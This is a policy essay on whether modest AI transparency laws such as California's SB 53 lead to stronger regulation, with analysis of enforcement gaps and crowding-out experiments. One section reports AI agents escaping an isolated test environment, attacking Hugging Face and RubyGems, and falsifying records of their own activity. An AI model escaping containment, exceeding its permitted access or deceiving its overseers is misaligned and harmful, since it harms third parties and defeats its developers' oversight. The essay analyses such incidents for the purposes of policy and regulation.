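# Modest AI transparency rules: stepping stones, substitutes or regulatory ratchets

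## Modest AI rules and three predictions about them

An AI transparency law requires developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks. Typically, a developer must publish a safety plan, report serious incidents to a government office and leave employees free to raise concerns. The law does not set a minimum level of safety for models. California enacted the first such law in the United States, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in September 2025. Similar frameworks have followed in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the California law.

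Governments could go further with binding safety rules or licensing. A binding safety rule sets a standard that a developer must meet regardless of its own plan, such as a ban on releasing any model that poses an unreasonable risk of mass harm. Under licensing, a company cannot train or release a model until a public authority approves it.

Much of the argument over transparency laws concerns their effect on these stronger rules. Some people expect disclosure to prepare the way for binding rules if the evidence calls for them. Others expect disclosure to replace binding rules, because legislators will feel they have dealt with AI. Still others expect disclosure duties to grow into licensing whether or not the danger is real, and think nobody will be able to repeal it.

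### How opponents came to agree

In 2024 California fought over SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed binding safety rules on frontier developers. It would have required safety protocols before training began, the ability to shut a model down and independent audits, and it would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk, as a legislative analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes it. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst who later advised the White House, opposed the bill. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance and alignment researcher at OpenAI, disagreed with him about it, and still did in October 2024, when the two published a joint proposal, the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They wanted four things:

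- When a company first observes a novel and major capability in a model, as measured by its own safety plan, it tells the public that the capability exists. It need not explain how it got there, and a federal institute could pass on the news without naming the company.
- The company publishes the document that lays down which goals and principles it trains the model to follow. Anthropic and OpenAI had already released documents of this kind.
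- The company publishes its safety case, meaning its explanation of why the model will pursue the intended goals, or at least why it will not cause a catastrophe. It may redact sensitive intellectual property.
- Employees who report violations of the law or extreme risks get legal protection. Ball and Kokotajlo suggested starting from the whistleblower clauses of SB 1047, which both thought had ended up close to ideal.

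Each measure could be a law or a voluntary commitment. The proposal differs sharply from licensing because scientists and the public would read and criticize safety cases, but no regulator would approve or reject them.

Ball and Kokotajlo were both uncertain how AI would develop. They noted that forecasts for the coming decade ranged from something like the invention of word processing to the rise of a species more capable than humans, while the research that might narrow the range was moving into a few companies that rarely published it. A badly informed public could then pass "clueless laws" that do harm, or do nothing when some response was merited. Disclosure lowers the chance of both mistakes, and they thought it had less of a downside than other regulation if the worries about AI proved unfounded.

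A year later, Kokotajlo joined a second agreement, this time with people whose forecasts were much further from his own. He, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen had worked on *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had written *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet and expects change to come gradually. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median dates between 2030 and 2035 for AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can do. Kapoor and Narayanan expected that for at least 50 years there would still be many jobs in which humans outperform the best AI. Yet members of both camps spent two days at a workshop in July 2025 looking for strong disagreements about the near term and found none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher who had attended, brought the group together and drafted what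 became *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk that November.

The five agreed that the law should require frontier developers to be open about their safety measures, and that developers should release detailed reports on how and why they believe their systems are safe. They wanted stronger whistleblower protection and legal safe harbors for independent safety researchers. They also wanted independent auditors to evaluate systems regularly during training and again at the end, which is more than Ball and Kokotajlo had asked for. They agreed that the government needs its own technical experts to follow the industry, evaluate models where national security is at stake, and coordinate defences that have to be put in place by others besides the AI companies. All five thought rapid capability gains made in secret would be dangerous, though they disagreed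 about whether AI systems that improve AI research could produce an explosion of such gains.

Supporting disclosure doesn't commit anyone to a standard that a model would have to pass. People who expect AI to be dangerous can support it because they think the reports will be alarming, while others can support it because they think the reports will be dull. They agree on the rule but may disagree about what it should lead to.

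### What SB 53 requires

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) rejected the earlier bill as not based on enough evidence about actual risks. He then asked a group of academics and policy experts for recommendations. Their June 2025 report called for targeted interventions, and Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, revised SB 53 to bring it closer to their advice (Tran 2025, *Governing Frontier AI*).

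Amendments narrowed the bill further. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and took contractors out of the whistleblower provisions. The narrower approach won over some opponents of SB 1047. Tran names Ball, the venture capitalist Martin Casado and the Harvard researcher Ben Brooks among those who praised SB 53 as more balanced. Anthropic was the only major developer to support the bill openly, while OpenAI, Meta and Google lobbied against it.

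The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, such a model. The heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Brookings estimates in *What is California's AI safety law?* that the law covers roughly five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

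The statute's central term is "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

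| What a developer must provide | Who must do it | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | The public | Review every year; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Transparency report on a new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments | The public | Before or at release |
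| Summary of catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models | Large frontier developers | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets |
| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| Notice of an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours |

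The central part of SB 53 is the safety framework, the developer's plan for finding and limiting catastrophic risks. It must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does then, whether it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The company decides how to address each topic, but SB 53 goes a little beyond disclosure because a company that doesn't follow its own framework violates the law.

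A "critical safety incident" usually involves harm that has already happened. Either someone has died or been injured after a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) were stolen or tampered with, or after a loss of control, or a catastrophic risk has come to pass. A developer must also report a model that deceives it in order to subvert its controls, even if no harm has followed, when the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Members of the public can also report incidents.

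Whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the transparency law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The company may not retaliate against them or use a contract to silence them. If an employee shows in court that the disclosure contributed to their dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

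Only the Attorney General can sue for civil penalties, which apply only to large frontier developers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or at most 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue.

Parts of the statute were written with later laws in mind. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an anonymized annual report on incidents. The Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to redefine who counts as a frontier developer, though only the legislature can make the change. In its findings, the legislature acknowledges that smaller companies' models may one day need additional legislation. Ziosi and colleagues write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", and describe its purpose as generating evidence for future policy. This is good evidence of what the law's supporters intend, but rather weak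 evidence of its eventual effects.

### Substitute, stepping stone, ratchet

The effect of a modest law is the difference between a world that has it and an otherwise identical world that does not. The three predictions concern its effect on the chance that binding safety rules, including licensing, arrive by some later date. If the modest law lowers that chance, it is a substitute. If it raises the chance, it is either a stepping stone or a ratchet. With a stepping stone, the later rules are more likely to come when the risk proves serious, and legislators can undo them if it does not. With a ratchet, the later rules come regardless of the evidence and are hard to reverse. If the modest law does not change the chance, all three predictions fail.

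An example with invented numbers shows why counting later rules is not enough. Suppose that the risk from frontier models is equally likely to prove high or low, and that binding rules would follow in 30% of cases overall if there were no modest law.

| Invented world | Binding rules if risk is high | Binding rules if risk is low | Binding rules overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No modest law | not specified | not specified | 30% |
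| Modest law as substitute | not specified | not specified | 20% |
| Modest law as stepping stone | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| Modest law as ratchet | 45% | 45% | 45% |

The substitute lowers the chance of binding rules by ten percentage points from the baseline. The stepping stone and the ratchet each raise it by fifteen, to 45%, so the overall frequency of binding rules cannot distinguish them. They differ in which cases get the rules. In the stepping-stone world, binding rules arrive in 60% of the high-risk half of cases and 30% of the low-risk half. If binding rules are the right response to high risk and the wrong one to low risk, the legislature errs there in 35 cases out of 100: 20 in which the risk is high and no rules come, and 15 in which the risk is low and rules come anyway. In the ratchet world it errs in 50 out of 100, no better than chance. Ball and Kokotajlo wanted disclosure to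 make both kinds of mistake rarer.

The table covers only the adoption of rules. The burden of the 15 unnecessary cases depends on whether legislators can repeal those rules. A real law could also lead to rules that are adopted in response to evidence but never repealed, which would put it somewhere between a stepping stone and a ratchet.

The 30% baseline may also hide a difference between high-risk and low-risk cases. Suppose that without the modest law, binding rules would have followed in 45% of high-risk cases and 15% of low-risk ones. The average is still 30%, but the gap is already 30 points, the same as in the stepping-stone world. The modest law would then have made binding rules 15 points more likely in both kinds of case, without making the legislature any more sensitive to evidence. Crediting disclosure with better-informed politics therefore requires knowing how well informed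 politics would have been without it.

The three labels are neutral. Someone confident that the risk is low might welcome a substitute because it prevents rules they think are harmful. The worry about substitution also applies to strong laws. Newsom complained that SB 1047, a much stronger bill, "could give the public a false sense of security".

We cannot observe California without SB 53, so even striking events there are hard to attribute to the law. In November 2026 a panel convened by Newsom recommended mandatory independent testing of models and a state power to order emergency shutdowns, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A stepping stone would lead to recommendations like these, and a ratchet might too. But Newsom had set up the panel after AI agents attacked governments, banks and private companies, and those attacks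 might have led to the same recommendations without SB 53. The case for crediting the law would be stronger if the panel had relied on incident reports filed under it, or on expertise that state agencies had built up to administer it.

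## What transparency laws leave unchecked

The argument that transparency laws will substitute for stronger regulation starts with the claim that they have little force. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, made this claim about SB 53 in November 2025, calling the law a good first step but "woefully inadequate" as a federal framework. It argued that nobody systematically verifies that companies keep their commitments and that the law sets no minimum for what those commitments must be. A company can also discard a commitment by publishing a new policy. This section tests these objections by following a safety framework from its first draft to a possible fine.

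### Writing and publishing a framework

A large frontier developer must publish a framework describing its approach to each of the statute's ten topics. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its analysis that developers need only explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. One topic is outside testing, but a company that uses no outside testers can apparently comply by saying so. Americans for Responsible Innovation concluded that a company could write, in effect, that it does almost nothing about these risks because it thinks they are unimportant. No official has to approve the framework before the company publishes it.

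The group pointed to New York's RAISE Act as a better model. The version the legislature first passed required companies to have reasonable safeguards and to avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. New York has since amended the act to align with California's law, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

In a letter defending SB 53, which the Assembly committee reproduced, Anthropic argued that competition could give developers growing reasons to cut back their voluntary safety and disclosure programs, and that a common duty to disclose would remove some of that pressure. This is a good argument for making publication compulsory, since a company can no longer stop publishing its framework because a rival has stopped. It is a weaker argument about what the frameworks contain, because competition can still push companies to write thinner ones, and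 only the embarrassment of publishing a thin framework discourages them.

SB 53 lets companies redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The law doesn't require anyone to compare the two versions. An investigator who wants the full text has to rely on general legal powers, whereas SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General request unredacted copies.

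### Checking whether a company follows it

Under transparency laws, an AI company chooses and runs the tests for its own risk assessments, then writes the summary it publishes with a new model. Nobody is required to repeat the tests or check whether they found little risk because the model is safe or because the testing was careless.

Americans for Responsible Innovation expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions, and so to reach only fairly egregious cases. The experts whose report shaped SB 53 wrote that "transparency alone is insufficient", citing the tobacco industry's record of distorting public understanding, and recommended independent verification. Some later state laws include the audits that California dropped.

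*California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis*, a broader assessment published by Stanford Law School, scores SB 53 against ten principles on a four-level scale. The law gets "partial" for security, transparency and cooperation, "vague" for five others, including safety and accountability, and "absent" for data stewardship and explainability. The reasons for the individual scores are more informative than the low overall result, because some of the principles cover matters that SB 53 was not meant to regulate, such as intellectual property in training data. Accountability scores low because the law requires no independent audit, and safety partly because the law never forbids a release. The analysis finds a gap even in transparency, since the law includes no test of whether readers understand what companies disclose.

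SB 53 does punish lying. A frontier developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, and a large one may not mislead the public about whether it follows its framework. This gives a company's lawyers a reason to check its safety claims before publication. But the ban exempts statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so a company that ran poor tests and sincerely reported a reassuring result may have broken no rule. The ban also does little to uncover lies. Uncovering one still requires somebody with inside knowledge or a good reason to investigate.

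Whistleblowers can supply some of that knowledge. But SB 53's special protections cover only a company's own safety staff and, as the Assembly committee pointed out, exclude external testers and auditors. These people are best placed to compare a company's private results with its public account. Industry groups thought the special rules unnecessary because California already protects employees who report violations of the law. That older protection probably became more valuable with SB 53, which makes it unlawful for a large developer to ignore its published safety framework. An engineer outside the safety team who reports a developer for doing so can plausibly claim to be reporting a violation. An engineer who reports a danger that breaks no rule has a weaker claim.

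Outside experts can check a company's published documents against each other. In February 2026, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). The framework called for special safeguards to prevent models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. OpenAI treated the model as high-risk, but the Midas Project saw no sign that the company had put those safeguards in place before release.

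OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report released with the model, the company had tried to clarify that the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, Fortune reported.

The dispute gives each side some evidence. Outsiders could spot a possible breach from what OpenAI had published, without a leak or a subpoena, which is how supporters of disclosure hope the law will work. But they could not settle whether it was a breach. For that, the Attorney General would have to sue and a court would have to decide what OpenAI had promised.

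### Changing a promise

A company that no longer wants to keep a commitment can rewrite its framework instead of arguing over what the commitment means. It must publish its reasons, but SB 53 does not require them to be good, and no regulator can reject the change. The company has 30 days to publish, so the public may learn of the change up to a month late. Americans for Responsible Innovation is right about this freedom, which follows from letting each company set its own standard.

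Publication still makes it riskier for a company to weaken its framework, because journalists, customers and legislators can compare the old text with the new one and judge the explanation, and a false explanation could bring a penalty. A company that departs from its framework without telling anyone breaks the law. The law therefore gives more protection against secret retreats than against open ones, which it does little to prevent, particularly if competitors are retreating too and no company expects to lose customers over it.

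Enforcing promises may also affect which promises companies make. It is easier for an outsider to prove that a company broke a precise commitment, such as running a named test before every release, than a commitment to "appropriate" testing. If only the precise version creates legal exposure, a cautious lawyer will recommend the vague one. The OpenAI dispute shows how useful ambiguous wording can be once somebody alleges a breach, but it doesn't show that a company chose vague wording to avoid liability, since ambiguity can have ordinary causes.

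### What a breach costs

SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for the companies it covers. A developer at the $500 million annual revenue threshold brings in that much about every seventeen and a half hours, and one with annual revenue of $20 billion does so every 26 minutes. If delaying a release to finish the promised tests would cost the larger company more than half an hour's revenue, the fine alone gives it little reason to wait.

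The cap applies to each violation, so several breaches could cost more, and a lawsuit also brings legal costs and bad publicity. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations objected in a joint letter to the legislature that a company might owe $1 million for a paperwork error, and they asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes. Their complaint has some merit when the violation is a late form. For a knowing breach of a safety commitment, a fixed cap is a poor deterrent because it doesn't grow with what the company stands to gain. SB 1047 would have tied penalties to the cost of the computing used to train the model, at up to 10% for a first offence and 30% for a repeat. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million.

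The lower penalty was one of several concessions. The Assembly committee had approved an earlier version of SB 53 by 10 votes to 0, and lawmakers then narrowed it to address opponents' concerns.

| Provision | Earlier version | Version that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Revenue at which the heavier duties begin | $100 million | $500 million |
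| Critical safety incidents | Several categories did not depend on actual harm | Those categories require actual harm |
| Risk assessments for models in internal use | Public | Summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence |
| False or misleading statements | Banned | Banned, with an exception for reasonable statements in good faith |
| Changes to the definition of a covered developer | Attorney General could make them by regulation | Only the legislature can make them, with advice from the Department of Technology |

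At least one change strengthened the bill. An earlier California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysis describes a catastrophic risk as one that would cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas the final law counts 50 deaths or serious injuries. But the cuts fell heavily on the provisions that would have let someone outside the company check its work. Even the old penalty was modest, equal to less than four and a half hours' revenue for the $20 billion company. Losing the audits probably mattered more than the change in penalty, because a penalty of any size has little effect if nobody discovers the breach.

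### Would SB 53 have required a report on the Hugging Face breach?

Incident reporting is supposed to make up for some of this by telling the state when precautions have failed. The most important case so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities. AI agents escaped the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents involved took part in the attack, and some falsified the records of their own activity. An internal model that OpenAI said it did not intend to release was mainly responsible, though agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month, also took part.

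OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly, but it is less clear whether California law required it to tell the state. Three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident require harm that no public account of this breach suggests. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but a loss of control counts only if someone dies or is injured. The catastrophic-risk category covers autonomous cyberattacks, but only when the damage reaches a scale that no report of this breach described.

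The remaining kind, in which a model deceives its developer, does not require harm, and falsified records could qualify. OpenAI would struggle to argue that it had set out to elicit deception, because the test was meant to measure hacking. It could more easily dispute whether the deception showed a material increase in catastrophic risk.

One can therefore argue that the company has a duty to report, but only on the ground of deception, and the company itself first judges whether that ground applies. In *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions*, the Institute for Law & AI concluded that incidents in which an agent breaks out of its test environment and carries out a cyberattack "will often not be covered" by SB 53. The institute also noted that public data does not show whether the internal model exceeded the law's computing threshold. If it did not, SB 53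 would not require any report about that model. California's government has since called for a definition that covers losses of control like this one.

Even a report that SB 53 clearly required could contain little detail. The developer only has to give the date of the incident, explain why it qualifies as one, state whether the model was in internal use and include a "short and plain" description. SB 53 does not authorize the Office of Emergency Services to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report. The law also exempts incident reports from public records requests, so unless the company disclosed more, outsiders would learn only what appears in the annual anonymized summary.

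The reporting deadline runs from the day the developer discovers an incident, so a company with poor monitoring will have less to report. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The quarterly summaries of risk from internal use have the same weakness, because they cover only the assessments a company chose to carry out. The Institute for Law & AI therefore wants California to require reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. It also wants events such as an autonomous cyberattack or a model's escape from its controls to be reportable whether or not harm follows. Companies would have less room to interpret these observable events in their own favor than they have when judging "materially increased" risk.

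OpenAI did report the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises frontier models, but the EU AI Act may not have required it to. The Act requires developers of these models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Its definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the Institute for Law & AI argues that the breach could plausibly count only as harm to property, and that the Act appears to mean physical property.

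The Commission has filled the gap with guidelines that treat serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. OpenAI has signed the EU's Code of Practice, which calls for a report if a model directly or indirectly leads to such a breach. Neither document is legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so a company that ignores them risks enforcement action.

A second uncertainty is whether the reporting duty covers models that a company has never put on the European market. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on July 9, while the incident was already under way, so its involvement gave the EU a more natural basis for requiring a report than the internal model's did. An attack carried out entirely by unreleased models might have fallen outside the duty on a narrow reading of the Act.

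Other incidents suggest that EU law does not reliably produce reports either. In May 2026 OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office, and it has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The EU rules gave regulators a stronger claim to be told about the Hugging Face incident than SB 53 did, but companies still have considerable room to decide which incidents count as reportable.

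### Enforcement so far

California Attorney General Rob Bonta does not appear to have sued anyone for penalties under SB 53 by mid-November 2026, but he sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face breach. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misleading the public about its precautions and failing to follow its own internal policies. Its title page cites two older bodies of law, on unfair competition and public nuisance.

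Unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support a claim under it. The older laws also offer remedies beyond a fine. California wants court orders against OpenAI's practices and the surrender of any profits from misconduct, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The civil penalties it seeks are only $2,500 per defendant for each violation. The state would have to prove 200 violations against each of the two named defendants to match one maximum penalty under SB 53.

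OpenAI says it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address its models' misaligned behaviour, and that California's suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

The suit weakens the claim that published promises are worthless, because a state can use a company's public assurances against it. It also shows how much California still depends on investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during tests. Some of these incidents may not have involved an attack on anyone. The Attorney General had by then opened a formal investigation and issued subpoenas, and he alleges that OpenAI still refuses to give detailed information about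 all the incidents it knows of.

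## How a weak rule can reduce support for a stronger one

A law with these gaps could still be better than nothing, but pessimists argue that it makes a better law less likely by giving people a false sense of safety.

This could happen in three ways. Voters may hear that AI companies now have to publish safety plans, conclude that the government has dealt with the problem and stop asking for more. Legislators have limited time for any one subject, and once they have passed an AI safety law they can claim credit for it and move on. Companies that oppose a new bill can point to the existing law and ask everyone to wait until its results are in. (A weak federal law can also override stronger state laws, but that works through its legal force, whatever anyone believes about safety.)

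A weak law reduces voters' support for a stronger one only if they overestimate it, but it can reduce support even among legislators and companies that don't. A senator who knows that SB 53 is weak can still decide that the legislature has spent enough time on AI this session. Better public information would therefore help with voters but might do little about a full legislative calendar.

### Experiments on displaced support

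The most detailed evidence concerns nudges, which change how a choice is presented but leave people free to choose, for example by enrolling households in a green electricity plan unless they opt out. Richard Thaler, an economist who helped popularize nudges, pointed out that critics who thought nudges displaced stronger policies had cited only an op-ed by George Loewenstein and Peter Ubel. Loewenstein, David Hagmann and Emily Ho then ran six experiments to test whether nudges have this effect, as they describe in *The Hidden Cost of Nudging*.

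Participants imagined themselves as policymakers. In the first experiment, half of them could accept or reject a carbon tax of $40 per ton. The other half could adopt the tax, the green electricity nudge, both or neither. Support for the tax was 70% in the first group but only 55% in the second. Some later experiments instead varied the order, so that some participants decided on the nudge before the tax.

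| Participants | Stronger policy | Support without the nudge, or before it | Support with the nudge, or after it | Significant at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 online | Carbon tax | 70% | 55% | Yes |
| 800 online | Carbon tax | 72% | 63% | No |
| Same 800, other half | Carbon tax, with its costs spelled out | 46% | 38% | No |
| 802 online | Carbon tax, with its costs spelled out | 45% | 26% | Yes |
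| Same 802, other half | The same tax, but with a pension nudge | 44% | 44% | No |
| 1,208 online | Carbon tax | 61% | 43% | Yes |
| Same 1,208, other half | Larger social security contributions and benefits | 59% | 41% | Yes |
| 641 graduates of a public policy school | Carbon tax | 76% | 59% | Yes |
| Same 641 | Larger social security contributions and benefits | 64% | 54% | No |
| 757 online | Carbon tax | 70% | 60% | No |

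Support fell in every comparison where the nudge addressed the same problem as the stronger policy. Several of the individual drops could be due to chance, but the pooled environmental experiments show a drop of 0.3 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.37. The pension nudge did not change support for the carbon tax, so participants weren't simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. Deciding on the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge.

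The last experiment also tested two ways of removing the effect. Some participants who saw the nudge first learned how little it would do about total emissions, and 72% of them supported the tax. Others learned that the government could use the revenue to cut other taxes, and 73% supported it. Both figures are slightly above the 70% among people who had decided on the tax first. Support for the nudge stayed at roughly 80% throughout, so telling people how little it would achieve barely reduced support for it.

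Participants in the first experiment showed a false sense of safety, rating the nudge and the tax about equally effective although the tax would cut emissions far more. But Hagmann and colleagues found that the nudge also reduced support for the tax among people who knew the tax was more effective. They suspect that people dislike paying for a solution and welcome a reason not to.

People can also reassure themselves with their own efforts. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Japan began a national campaign to save electricity. Seth Werfel, then a graduate student at Stanford, surveyed about 12,000 people there and gave half of them a checklist of energy-saving actions to tick. The checklist only reminded people of savings they had already made. Yet according to a Stanford press release, Kubota (2017), *Emphasizing individual solutions to big issues can reduce support for government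 efforts*, those who received it were about 13 percent less likely to support a higher tax on carbon emissions.

Werfel later gave the checklist to about 200 people who had not received it before. Support for government action fell most among those who ticked the most boxes. This is weaker evidence than the original comparison because he could not randomly assign how much energy people had saved, but it fits his explanation that people thought they had done enough. A checklist with one very easy action had no effect. *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017) covers experiments with more than 14,000 participants. In it, Werfel suggests that the checklist made people see individual action as more important relative to regulation, and energy as a less important issue. A separate test of whether feeling morally good about oneself reduces support was inconclusive.

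Company behavior is a closer comparison for AI. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials. Participants gave their views on strict rules, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink, then gave them again after reading about a voluntary program. The program was either deep (containers with 70% recycled content) or shallow (30%), and either all companies or half of them took part. Modest programs reduced support for strict regulation in all three groups, and the effect was strongest when the whole industry joined.

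In simulations based on this work, Malhotra (2019) reports that supporters of regulation dominate in 68% of cases when companies do nothing, 16% when every company joins a shallow program, and 4% when every company joins a deep one. An industry can therefore get most of the political benefit of a deep program from a shallow one, with much less effort. These results are simulated and don't show what any legislature did, but their ranking is informative. People paid more attention to how many companies had joined than to what the companies had agreed to do.

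### Results that point the other way

Some later work supports displacement. Landcare Research's *Crowding out* describes a survey of 1,846 owners of small rural properties in New Zealand, some of whom first read about the importance of saving energy and reducing waste. Reading this reduced their support for climate policy, and was less likely to reduce their support for biodiversity policy.

But *Moderating spillover* (2021) also tested the effect of thinking about one's own green behavior and found that it rarely harms support for climate policy and can increase it. Harm appeared only under particular conditions, one of which was that the policy's costs seemed to fall on individuals rather than industry. Werfel's carbon tax and the New Zealand proposal to raise fuel prices both look like costs to individuals. The costs of a licensing rule for frontier models would fall on a handful of very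 large companies, not directly on voters' household bills.

Voluntary action by companies can backfire on them too. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019) tested whether company announcements, such as those about cage-free eggs, make people think a law is unnecessary or alert them to a problem that needs one. The results suggest that announcements can increase support for legislation, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that any visible effort by an industry reduces public concern. The effect may depend on whether people recognized the problem before the companies acted.

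### How much of this applies to AI laws

All of these experiments recorded what people said shortly after reading about a small measure, but a law operates for years while its supporters and opponents keep talking about it. No comparable experiment on AI policy seems to exist. A useful one would describe SB 53 to a random half of the participants, ask everybody whether they support licensing, and ask again months later.

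The experiments in which people decided on the nudge first most closely match the order of events in California, where the weak law already exists and the question is what to add. In that order, support for the carbon tax was 18 percentage points lower among the 1,208 online participants, which turned a majority into a minority. Among the policy graduates it was 17 points lower, but a majority still supported the tax. Whether a drop of this size defeats a bill can therefore depend on how close the vote would otherwise have been.

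Participants were also shown the weak measure, whereas most voters have probably never read a description of SB 53, and a law can't reassure people who don't know it exists. It is therefore rather doubtful that the results apply to public opinion. The effect is more of a concern among legislators, officials and activists, who do follow these laws.

The larger difference is that a transparency law, unlike a green electricity nudge, keeps producing information about the problem it addresses. SB 53 requires incident reports and published safety frameworks, some of which may be alarming. The experiments capture the reassurance people get when a measure is adopted, but not what they learn from it afterwards. That reassurance could still outweigh the effect of the new information, particularly if the reports are as brief and as heavily redacted as the law allows.

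### Legislators and companies

There is less evidence on people in government, but it suggests that expertise does little to prevent this effect. A little over half of the policy graduates in the nudge experiments had worked in positions where they influenced public policy, and the nudge reduced their support for both the carbon tax and the social security expansion. The officials in the study by Malhotra and colleagues reacted to voluntary programs much as voters did.

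These studies measure officials' opinions. They don't measure how legislators divide their time or what they want credit for, which could matter more. SB 53 partly guards against legislators moving on to other subjects, because the annual incident report and the annual advice on whom the law should cover give them a reason to return to this one, although they can receive a report and do nothing with it.

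Companies have an obvious reason to use this effect. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Egorov and Harstad model a contest between a company, activists who can boycott it and a government that might regulate it. The option to regulate itself helps the company when there is a regulator, because the company can act first and prevent public rules. Without a regulator, the option hurts the company, because activists will keep up a costly boycott to make it regulate itself. In this model, companies regulate themselves partly in response to a credible threat of stricter rules. Malhotra suggests that the vaping company JUUL restricted shop sales of sweet and fruity flavors to prevent a ban on all flavors or on all shop sales.

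AI companies can use an existing law in the same way, as industry groups did when they cited California's older whistleblower protections to argue against the new ones in SB 53. Their argument had some merit but failed. It shows how easily opponents can use an existing rule, even one that legislators wrote for a different purpose, to argue against a new one.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. Their companies agreed to four layers of checks:

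- Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. These cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking systems.
- An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditors.

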